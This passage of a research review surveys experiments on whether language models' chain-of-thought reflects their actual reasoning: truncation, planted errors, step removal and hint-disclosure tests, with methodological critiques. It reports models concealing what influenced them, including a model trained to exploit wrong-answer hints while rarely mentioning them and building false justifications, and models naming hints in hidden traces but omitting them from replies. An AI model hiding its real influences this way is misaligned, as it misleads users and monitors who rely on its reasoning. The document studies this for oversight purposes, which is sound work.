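The experiment covers one model on synthetic conversations, and non-reasoning mode is less lopsided on most tasks. But the confound could arise wherever an edit pushes a model from the typical behaviour of one mode towards that of the other. A step-removal test could control for it by replacing each deleted step with a neutral sentence of the same length.

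### Changing the evidence along with the trace

Li and colleagues tested whether an answer comes from the old reasoning or from a fresh look at the question by making the two disagree. They took questions that require facts from two passages and edited the passages to support a different answer, for instance by changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace. A model wrote one trace from the original passages and another from the edited ones. The researchers then paired each trace with the other version of the passages and asked for an answer, which showed whether the model had followed the trace or the passages.

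They tried several ways of asking. For Qwen3-14B, with 638 pairs of passages, the results were as follows:

| How the model answers | Follows the old trace | Follows the current passages |
|---|---|---|
| Continues from the old trace in its thinking block | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| New request with reasoning off, old trace in the prompt | 34.0% | 60.1% |
| New request with fresh reasoning, old trace supplied as notes | 4.4% | 86.6% |

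The last two rows resemble step-removal tests that ask a hybrid model again with reasoning off and on. Allowing fresh reasoning cut the share of answers that followed the supplied trace from 34.0% to 4.4%. The model's accuracy when it first reasoned from these passages was 90.2%, so it behaved almost as it would have without the old trace. Deleting a line from that trace would have changed its answers little.

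This is the best evidence so far that re-solving could lower step necessity in reasoning mode, although the setup differs from Basu and Chakraborty's. The prompt for fresh reasoning warned the model that the notes might be outdated or wrong, whereas their removal request tells it to base its answer on the reasoning. The reasoning was also short and prompted, with old traces averaging 68 tokens, so the result might not hold for a model's usual long trace. And a trace that contradicts the evidence gives a model more reason to disregard it than a trace with one sentence missing.

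A deletion test would have missed most of the difference between the first two rows. When the passages and the trace agreed, removing the whole trace lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 6.6 points if the model continued from its thinking block and by 3.7 points if it answered a new request with reasoning off. Those losses are fairly similar, but the share of answers that followed the current passages differed by 46 points between the two rows.

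The order of the material also mattered. In the new request with reasoning off, 60.1% of answers followed the passages when they came after the old trace, but only 28.8% did when they came before it. Basu and Chakraborty's removal request puts the review before the steps, while their single-step request puts it after the step. If models generally give more weight to what comes last, the single-step request encourages them to rely on the review, which would inflate sufficiency. The two rates would then differ partly because of the order, and not only because of how much reasoning the model saw.

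For film reviews, the equivalent experiment would pair the steps written about a favourable review with an unfavourable review. If the model answered "favourable", that would show it was using the steps, and if it answered "unfavourable", that would show it was judging the new review afresh.

### The controls missing from the Grok comparison

Basu and Chakraborty's comparison of Grok 4 Fast's two modes had none of these controls. They didn't re-ask the model with every step intact, replace a deleted step with filler or a paraphrase, or pair the steps with a different review. They also don't report their output limits, so readers can't judge how likely a hidden trace was to be cut off.

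Re-solving could therefore explain the very low necessity on film reviews with reasoning on. The comparison also cannot rule out the earlier suggestions that general instability explains the figure for reviews with reasoning off, and that failed replies explain the figure for mathematics with reasoning on.

Two small changes would have narrowed this down. The researchers could have sent every follow-up request to the non-reasoning setting, whichever mode had written the steps, so that the model had no new hidden trace in which to re-solve the question. It could still have reasoned in its reply, but the researchers could have seen that. They could also have asked again with all the steps intact, which would have added one request to the fifteen that a six-step reply already needs.

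## Cutting the trace short, or planting an error in it

A model can start its reasoning over when it gets a new request. Researchers who run the model themselves can avoid this by editing its reasoning in place. Some stop the trace partway and force an answer. Others insert a mistake and make the model continue from there to see how it responds.

### The first tests

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tried both on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and altered them in four ways:

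- They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had a second model rewrite one sentence with a mistake in it, then let the original model continue.
- They replaced the chain with rows of dots of various lengths.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the chain, then let the original model continue.

The dots didn't improve accuracy, and the reworded chains worked about as well as the originals. So the benefit of reasoning didn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with, or from information hidden in the wording.

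One question shows how a planted mistake can affect later steps. In an imaginary country, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the second model changed the 24% in the chain to 20%, the original model went on to calculate 6%. That wasn't one of the options, and the model picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The answers depended on the chain far more in some tasks than in others. The last two columns of this table give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut the chain or planted a mistake.

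| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On LogiQA, reasoning hardly improved accuracy, but the answers depended on the reasoning more than in any other task except AQuA.

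To study the effect of model size, the team used a measure that took less compute, the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, the 175-billion-parameter model kept its answer more often than the 13-billion-parameter model. In a separate addition experiment, models kept their answers more often when the sums were easier. Both results suggested that a model relies on its reasoning when the task is hard for that model.

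Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, objected that this measure may say little about reasoning. Weak models often favour one letter whatever the question, so their answers stay the same with or without a chain of thought. To correct for this, they divided the measure by the share of letters that stayed the same when they shuffled the options:

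corrected score = (answers unchanged by reasoning) / (letters unchanged by shuffling).

The corrected score closely tracked accuracy across models and tasks, with an R² of 0.74, compared with 0.025 before the correction. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model that is right 95% of the time both with and without reasoning must give the same answer at least 90% of the time. A high score may therefore mean only that the questions were easy for the model.

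The objection applies most directly to the comparison with no reasoning, but it also applies to truncation tests, because cutting a chain after zero sentences is the same comparison. Any truncation test therefore needs to separate questions the model could answer without reasoning from those that required it.

### Finding the sentence where the answer settles

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made that separation and used truncation to find the point in a trace where a reasoning model settles on its answer. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. The method has four steps:

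1. Let the model reason normally, and split its trace into n sentences.
2. For every i from 0 to n, keep only the first i sentences, close the thinking block and add a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model may then write at most 64 tokens, which leaves little room for fresh working.
3. Record pᵢ, the probability of the most likely next token, as the model's confidence in whatever answer it is about to give.
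4. Find the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁).

They call sentence i* the *commitment boundary*. Suppose the confidence values for a five-sentence trace are 0.20 before the first sentence, then 0.22, 0.25, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96 after each sentence. The third sentence is the boundary because it adds 0.68, while the last two add only 0.03 in total.

Many real traces have a jump like this. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 settled after 13–23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

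The text before the boundary often showed the model switching answers. When the researchers stopped gpt-oss-20b in that part of the trace, it sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence. Traces with at least one such provisional answer were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens against 306). After the boundary, the model began sentences with "wait" and "but" about as often as before, so a reader can't use those words to tell whether its answer is still changing.

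The researchers excluded from these percentages any question that the model answered correctly with none of its trace, and any where the trace raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5. The model needed at least some of its reasoning for every remaining question, so the long tails aren't just the result of questions it could answer at once. The figures probably understate how early models settle on an answer across all questions, since the models often had the answer to the excluded ones before the first sentence of the trace.

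The method measures when a forced answer becomes available, which may be later than the steps that produced it. In the 17 × 24 example, the largest jump might come at the line 340 + 68 = 408, although the two lines before it did most of the calculation. The cue also pushes the model to answer when it might have kept reasoning, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge.

### Damaging the text on either side

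As a further check, the same team shifted randomly selected numbers in gpt-oss-20b's AIME 2025 traces by up to 5 in either direction. They then forced the model to give a new answer and counted how often it matched the original.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair. When the researchers changed numbers before the boundary, they also cut the trace off at the boundary, so the model couldn't recover the correct values from later text. When they changed numbers after the boundary, they kept the whole trace, including an undamaged first part that was enough to produce the answer on its own. Changing the early numbers while keeping the later text would have been a fairer comparison.

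The later text still seems to have some influence. Damaging half of its numbers left the answer unchanged in 72% of runs but changed it in the other 28%, even though removing the text does no harm and the model could have answered from the part before it.

A likely reason is that models copy answers they find in the text. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the final third of worked solutions to grade-school problems and gave them to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points when that line was absent. Corruption tests on solutions with such a line may therefore show where the answer is written rather than where the model works it out.

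Garcia also paired correct working with a wrong final line. Several models of around 7 billion parameters then got almost every problem wrong. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, followed the wrong line 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about 1% of the time. Larger models may be much harder to mislead this way, but the evidence for that trend comes from only a few models.

One control Garcia recommends is checking first that the model can't answer from the question alone. Otherwise, when corrupting the chain leaves the answer unchanged, we learn nothing about how the model uses a chain it does need. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), which tested 14 models on medical questions, illustrates the problem. Corrupting the chain didn't change accuracy, but in the open models, where the researchers could compare the two, asking for a chain hadn't improved on direct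 answers.

### How much of the trace is surplus?

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* gives much higher estimates of surplus reasoning than the commitment-boundary study does for gpt-oss-20b. Besides deleting single steps, its researchers cut correct traces after each step and forced an answer. If k* is the smallest number of opening steps that gives the right answer, and N is the total number of steps, then

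redundancy = 1 − k*/N.

Across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight pairings of model and problem set, the median trace needed only its first step. Even on the hardest level of MATH-500, redundancy was between 46% and 85%.

But this count starts at one step, so it includes problems that the model could solve with none. The rule also uses the first correct answer, even if the model would have switched to another one a few steps later.

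When the researchers had GPT-4o mini answer from the same shortened traces, redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%. The drop was almost 60 points for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and the researchers attribute this to the model's familiarity with its own writing style. A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 is better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini and could solve more of the problems without the trace.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for the answer in the model's activations instead. At the end of each step, they converted these into next-token probabilities and treated the model as committed once the correct answer passed 30%. They checked whether that answer had appeared in the written trace yet. Across nine models and seven sets of questions, the activations and the trace agreed at only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal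 had already stabilised but the model was still writing out its deliberation. Replacing the text of those steps changed accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points.

Agreement varied widely between tasks. It was 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on formal logic questions and 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on planning questions. It also tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more. A trace can therefore help a model without reliably showing when the model reached its answer. But the method tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one.

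In other studies, steps keep mattering until much later in the trace. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted individual steps and measured the fall in the model's confidence. In three model families, steps beyond 70–85% of the chain had little effect or even a harmful one. Garcia tested the models during generation and found that they settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. These experiments used different models, tasks and edits, so there is no single figure for how much of a trace a model could do without.

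### Planting an error and letting the model continue

Truncation shows whether the rest of the trace still matters. It can't show what the model would do if an earlier step were wrong. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this as follows:

1. Keep a question only if the model answers it correctly in at least three steps.
2. Change one step, at about a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through.
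3. Delete everything after the changed step.
4. Make the model continue from there, and compare its new answer with the original.

In one example, a woman has 5 apples and buys 3 more, for a total of 8. In the altered step, she buys 7, for a total of 12. The model can then continue in three ways. In *silent bypass*, it answers 8 without mentioning the error. In *self-correction*, it points out that the number in the problem was 3, then answers 8. In *error propagation*, it answers 12.

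The researchers argue that making the model continue from the altered step prevents it from solving the problem again, as it could if given a new request. This probably makes re-solving less likely, but the question is still in the model's context, so the model can still work out the answer again after the altered step. The advantage of having the model continue is that the researchers can see when it re-solves the problem.

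The table gives the share of cases in which the error propagated, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
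| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Every model propagated errors more often on the tasks where it was less accurate. DeepSeek propagated them less often on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu describe this as an exception, but it fits their own account because DeepSeek was also more accurate on MMLU. DeepSeek is an exception when compared with the other two models. It had by far the lowest accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, yet it propagated planted errors much less often there than they did.

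Gemma's 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people checked a small random sample by hand and found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The software had misread some correct answers as wrong. The order of the three tasks stayed the same in the hand check, with propagation in 15% of the MMLU cases and none of the GSM8K cases.

### Is it the difficulty or the kind of error?

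The first comparison was flawed because the planted errors were changed numbers and operations on GSM8K but misleading statements on the other two sets, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. Gemma might have resisted the GSM8K errors because they were weaker, not because the problems were easier.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers tried both kinds of error on GSM8K and on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard:

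| Kind of error | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of error propagated more often on the harder problems. In a regression on 28,584 continuations from all the tasks, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of error for 0.8%.

Those percentages make the result look cleaner than it is. They are shares of the variation the regression explained, not of all the variation in the outcomes. On multistep arithmetic, the kind of error made a difference of 46 percentage points, far more than the 12 points that difficulty added for misleading statements. The regression couldn't detect this difference because its multistep arithmetic category contained only numerical errors. On two other BIG-Bench Hard tasks, counting objects and evaluating logical expressions,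 numerical errors propagated in only 16% and 19% of cases. So the 64.5% comes from the one task where changing a number damages exactly the calculation the model has to do.

The subjects within MMLU provide a better comparison because they all use four options and the same five kinds of misleading statement. Propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology, where Gemma's accuracy was 93%, to 53.7% in global facts. It was 52.2% in college mathematics, where Gemma's accuracy was 36%. The size of the errors didn't explain the pattern either. In a separate test with changed numbers, adding 1 did about as much damage as doubling the number.

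On the hard questions, where the model is right only 36% of the time with four options, many of its correct answers are lucky or fragile, and almost any change to the trace could make them wrong. Rewording the step without adding an error would show how often that happens. Jia and Mu instead measured the share of words introduced by the error that reappeared in the continuation. This share was higher when the answer went wrong, but on MMLU it was only 3.8%, against 1.9% for silent bypass. This is fairly weak evidence that the model was following the planted claim in each case.

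Overall, the difficulty effect looks real, and it fits what Lanham's team saw with addition. Its exact size is much less certain.

### Difficulty depends on the mode

The same question can be hard for a hybrid model in one mode and easy in the other, as many AIME problems are for Qwen3-8B. If steps matter more when a question is hard for the model, they can matter more in one mode even if they matter equally in both modes on equally hard questions.

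Suppose planted errors propagate 40% of the time on questions that are hard for the model in its current mode, and 5% of the time on the rest. If 30% of the questions are hard with reasoning off, errors propagate in 15.5% of all cases. If only 5% are hard with reasoning on, the figure is about 6.8%. This more than twofold gap comes entirely from how many questions the model finds hard in each mode, but it could be mistaken for greater reliance on the steps with reasoning off. To remove this effect, an experimenter would have to compare questions on which the two modes have similar accuracy, which will often mean giving the reasoning mode harder ones.

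Where the error is placed matters just as much. In the DeepSeek experiment, the researchers planted errors in the visible steps, after the hidden trace had ended. If the intact trace was still in the model's context, it probably contained the correct answer, so the model only had to copy it, even when the original question was hard. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to self-checking that DeepSeek learned in training. That may be part of the reason, but copying from an intact hidden trace could produce the same rates without any checking.

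The same argument applies to Grok 4 Fast. In reasoning mode, it may have already done the difficult part of the task before it writes its visible steps. We would therefore expect it to depend less on those steps with reasoning on, both for film reviews and for grade-school mathematics. Basu and Chakraborty found this on film reviews, but their necessity scores for mathematics were higher with reasoning on.

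### When the model notices the mistake

Step necessity counts only changed answers, so it gives the same result whether a model corrects a planted error or ignores the step without saying so. But a model that corrects the error has used its reasoning, because it has compared the step with the question or its earlier working and rejected it.

Imagine planting 100 errors in each mode. With reasoning off, the model ignores 90 and follows 10. With reasoning on, it ignores 30, corrects 60 and follows 10. Both modes score 10% on changed answers, but the model visibly responded to the error in 10 cases with reasoning off and 70 with it on. (Even a correction doesn't prove that the model needed the original step. It shows only that the model was paying attention to the altered one.)

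Corrections are hard to count reliably. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort the continuations, with four versions of its instructions. Silent bypass made up between 4% and 89% of the cases in which the error didn't propagate, depending on the version. Much of the disagreement was over continuations that used the right number without mentioning the wrong one. The human checkers mostly called this bypass, and they reclassified 86 of the 119 cases that the main labels had counted as self-correction. The higher rates of self-correction in DeepSeek than in Gemma are therefore only suggestive.

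Models also make mistakes on their own, and *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares how thinking models and ordinary instruction-following models deal with them. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those that included self-correction reached the right answer more often, by 39 percentage points. But both types of model recovered at similar rates on MathVista and MMMU, two sets of questions about images, so better recovery didn't explain the thinking models' advantage there. The thinking models made logical errors less often, in 32–45% of cases, compared with 53–55% for the instruction-following models. Self-correction is easy to spot in a trace, so readers may overestimate how much of the benefit of reasoning comes from it.

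### RFEval's test for coherent changes

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) also checks whether a model's response to a planted argument makes sense. Its 7,186 test cases cover seven kinds of task, including mathematics, code, law and reviews of scientific papers. For each case, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer. The researchers put this argument at the start of the tested model's thinking block and let the model continue as if it had written the argument itself.

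They then had a language model identify the conclusion, or *stance*, of each part of the response: the reasoning, the explanation and the final answer. The response is *stance-consistent* if all the parts agree, or if a later part explicitly identifies what was wrong with an earlier one. The planted argument has *causal influence* if it changes the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. A model counts as faithful on a case only if

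χ(o) = 1, χ(o′) = 1 and κ(o, o′) = 1,

where o is the normal response, o′ is the response after the planted argument, χ indicates stance consistency and κ indicates causal influence. The researchers score only cases where the planted argument reaches a different conclusion from the model's own reasoning. If both favoured the same answer, an unchanged answer could mean either that the model followed the argument or that it ignored it.

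This design detects cases where a model's reasoning supports one option but its answer is another, which answer changes alone would miss. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of responses were unfaithful by this standard, mostly because their parts contradicted each other. Unlike the measure that Bentham's team criticised, the score was only weakly associated with accuracy after the researchers accounted for differences between models and tasks.

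RFEval still doesn't give full credit for catching an error. Suppose a model would normally choose A, reads a planted argument for B, finds the flaw, and concludes A in both its reasoning and its answer. The response is consistent, but neither conclusion has changed, so κ is 0 and the model counts as unfaithful. It would have passed if its reasoning had ended at B and its explanation had then identified the flaw and returned to A. Comparing modes on this score could therefore penalise reasoning mode for catching mistakes early.

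The model also needs a chance to recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) likewise planted text at the start of the thinking block, but left the block open so that the model could reconsider. It measured recovery by comparing the model's performance with and without the planted text. Closing the block immediately, as the commitment-boundary study did, removes that chance. Experimenters who compare modes need to make sure that the model has room to correct an error in both, since a short visible reply may leave much less room than an open thinking block.

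### Testing commercial models from outside

Few of these methods work on the hidden traces of commercial models. Han and colleagues explain that many services verify traces are genuine, which prevents outsiders from editing them. When the researchers put the planted argument into a conversation instead, models often mistook it for something the user had said.

Researchers can still plant errors in the reasoning text that commercial models do show. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested eleven models from Anthropic and OpenAI on 30 problems. For each problem, the model's reasoning was corrupted in four separate ways: an arithmetic error, reversed logic, a false fact and a missing step. The models had to give one answer that followed the corrupted reasoning and another worked out from scratch. Asking for both helps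 distinguish a model that can't follow the altered text from one that can but doesn't let it affect its own answer.

The reasoning counted as faithful in 56.1% of 1,320 trials. The rate was 67–69% for the newest large models and 35–42% for the smallest, the opposite of the size trend Lanham's team saw. Because the models were asked to follow the altered reasoning, part of the large models' higher rate may come from better instruction-following.

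When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, the same models found only 4.1% of the errors with a hint and 1.5% without. An earlier version of this test rewrote the reasoning as a list of numbered steps, and detection appeared to exceed 95% because the models only had to spot the text that didn't fit. Saffarini therefore recommends showing a model its reasoning in the original form. If the low rates hold up, answers that survive a planted error will usually be cases of silent bypass, at least outside a hidden trace.

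Researchers can also limit how much a model writes. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 (a later model than Grok 4 Fast). They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it between 10% and 70% of that number on AIME problems. With 30% of its usual tokens, Grok solved 80–90% of the problems, depending on whether it reasoned in code, comments or ordinary text. GPT-5.1 solved 10–27% and DeepSeek 7–47%.

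A limited trace was sometimes worse than none. DeepSeek solved 53% of the problems when told to answer without reasoning, but only 17% when it reasoned with half its usual tokens. The researchers suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads models. But they set the limit in advance and describe no step that closes an unfinished trace and asks for an answer. Many of DeepSeek's replies may therefore have been cut off before giving an answer, and would have been marked wrong even if the reasoning up to that point was sound.

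Grok's advantage is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It may reach its answers early and spend the remaining tokens checking them, or it may write more concisely when tokens are limited. xAI's limit also may not have covered the hidden trace, in which case the test would barely have restricted Grok. The percentages look like fractions of 30 problems, so a single problem would change a score by over 3 points.

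Grok 4.1 did need reasoning on harder problems. Grok, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek each solved only 3–10% of questions from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament when they had to answer directly. A model from the same family as Grok 4 Fast can therefore lose most of its reasoning tokens on one set of problems with little harm, but fail almost completely on another set without any reasoning.

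## Whether the model reports what influenced it, with and without reasoning

Hint tests examine whether a reader can learn from the trace why the model chose its answer. They change the question and leave the reasoning unedited. Cutting or corrupting the trace shows only whether the answer depends on it.

### How a hint test works

The usual version uses multiple-choice questions and has three steps:

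1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue pointing to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to D, and have a second model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence.

The result is

disclosure rate = (acknowledged switches to the cued option) / (all switches to the cued option).

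*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example about the culture once known as the temple-mound builders. The model correctly answers "Mississippian" without a cue, but switches to "Hohokam" when the prompt says that a professor favours that answer. One response counts as disclosing the professor's influence because it says that Mississippian seems the best fit but that the professor's choice deserves respect. Another does not count because it only asserts that the Hohokam built the temple mounds.

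Some switches have nothing to do with the cue. Chua and Evans found that models changed their answers about 1–5% of the time because of randomness or sensitivity to wording, whereas the cues made the reasoning models switch about 10–30% of the time. Counting chance switches makes the measured disclosure rate too low, because in those cases the model had no influence to disclose.

Switches to the other options provide a way to correct for this. With n options, let p be the share of questions on which the model moves to the cued option, and q the share on which it moves to any of the n − 2 options that are neither its original answer nor the cued one. If chance switches spread evenly, then

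corrected rate = raw rate × p / (p − q/(n − 2)).

Suppose there are four options, p is 20%, q is 4% and the raw disclosure rate is 45%. The model reached the cued option by chance on about 2% of the questions, so the corrected rate is 45% × 20/18 = 50%. The correction is too small when the cue points to the right answer, because a model on a second try is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

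The choice of judge can affect measured disclosure rates much more than chance does. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) scored the same 10,276 answer switches from twelve open-weight reasoning models in two ways. The first method searched for telltale phrases, such as a statement that the professor "said" something, and sent only the unmatched cases to a panel of models. The second asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The overall disclosure rate was 82.6% with the first method and 69.7% with the second. For the professor hint, the gap was wider, at 97.3% and 53.9%, because many traces mention the professor without saying that this settled the answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. Comparing disclosure rates across papers is therefore risky, and a comparison between reasoning on and off needs the same judge for both.

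### Reasoning models against separate non-reasoning models

Chua and Evans compared three reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. They told every model to think step by step, so both groups wrote a chain of thought. On the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the influence in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 7%. Other cues included a long argument for one option and an answer placed in the conversation as if the model had given it earlier. Another cue put a black square beside the correct option in worked examples and beside a possibly wrong option in the real question.

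| Cue | Qwen reasoning model | Gemini reasoning model | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Black square | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| Long argument | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Supposed earlier answer | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The advantage is large for the first three cues and small or absent for the fourth. When the user instead replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model of either kind acknowledged that this had changed its answer.

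Each of these pairs compares two separate models, not one hybrid model with reasoning switched on and off, so the differences could come from training or size as well as from having a reasoning mode. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model but were trained differently afterwards. The Qwen pair is QwQ-32B-Preview, which the Qwen team developed from Qwen2.5 models, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Chua and Evans suspect that the two Gemini models share a base, but Google hasn't published this.

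Models that reason at greater length might also disclose more simply because they mention more things. An earlier research note on the project, *Inference-Time-Compute*, reports that the reasoning models' chains were often two to five times as long as those of the non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning Qwen and Gemini models still wrote 10–15 sentences, enough to include one about the professor. Telling the non-reasoning models to include all relevant factors didn't significantly increase how often they disclosed it.

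A model could also get a high disclosure rate by mentioning every cue, including those that had no effect. To check for this, the researchers calculated precision, the share of acknowledgements that came with a real switch, and combined it with the disclosure rate in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × disclosure rate / (precision + disclosure rate).

The reasoning models still did better overall. Indiscriminate mentions therefore don't explain their advantage, though length may still contribute to it.

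Reasoning models disclose what influenced them more often than non-reasoning models do, but still not reliably. Anthropic's summary of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) gives average disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 across six kinds of hint. For more worrying hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it for brevity.

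Chen's team also trained a model on questions with planted hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded it for choosing those answers. The model learned to exploit the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time. Instead, it often constructed an argument for the wrong answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are unrelated models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of switching reasoning on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a non-reasoning mode, but Anthropic's summary doesn't include its disclosure rate in that mode.

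### The trace and the reply can disclose different things

A reasoning model can mention a hint in its hidden trace and leave it out of its reply. Young tested this by searching both for keywords. Averaged across the twelve models, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the replies.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the reply |
|---|---|---|
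| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorts 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted option over the correct one. The hint appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of them, only in the reply in 0.5%, in neither in 11.8%, and in both in the remaining cases, about 32%.

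Young takes the gap as evidence that models suppress what they have recognised, but the gap doesn't establish that. The prompt asked the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply with a letter and a sentence of explanation may leave out the hint along with nearly everything else in the trace. Keyword searches also count mentions that reject the hint. Even so, someone who can see only the replies would miss most references to hints.

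This complicates any comparison of a hybrid model's two modes. In non-reasoning mode, a researcher can search only the visible steps for mentions of what influenced the model. In reasoning mode, they can search the trace, the reply or both. GPT-OSS-120B would appear to report its influences very often if judged by its trace, and never if judged by its reply. A researcher would have to compare replies to measure how switching reasoning on affects what an ordinary user of a commercial model learns, but should also count the trace when measuring what someone monitoring the model internally learns.

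Young tested only reasoning models, so his results don't include any non-reasoning comparison. Disclosure rates varied widely with the hint and the model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate was 79.4% for a hint supposedly taken from a stolen answer key and 35.5% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Across models, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen's team reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible change in the model and a broader definition of disclosure explain the difference.

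A high disclosure rate can also coexist with a lot of hidden influence, because the rate covers only the answers that switched. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer 44.6% of the time and disclosed the hint in 68.3% of those switches. Seed-1.6-Flash switched 22.4% of the time and disclosed the hint in 39.7% of those switches. Multiplying each switching rate by the undisclosed share shows that both models switched without disclosing the hint on roughly 14% of hinted questions. If reasoning makes a hybrid model better at resisting cues, its disclosure rate could stay the same or fall while undisclosed influence becomes rarer. Researchers therefore need to report both rates for each mode.

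### Contradictory answers without a planted cue

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from influences in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for undisclosed influences in pairs of ordinary questions with opposite answers. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and an example response reasons correctly about the two hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one such response, it argues that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

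The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5% from an even split.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

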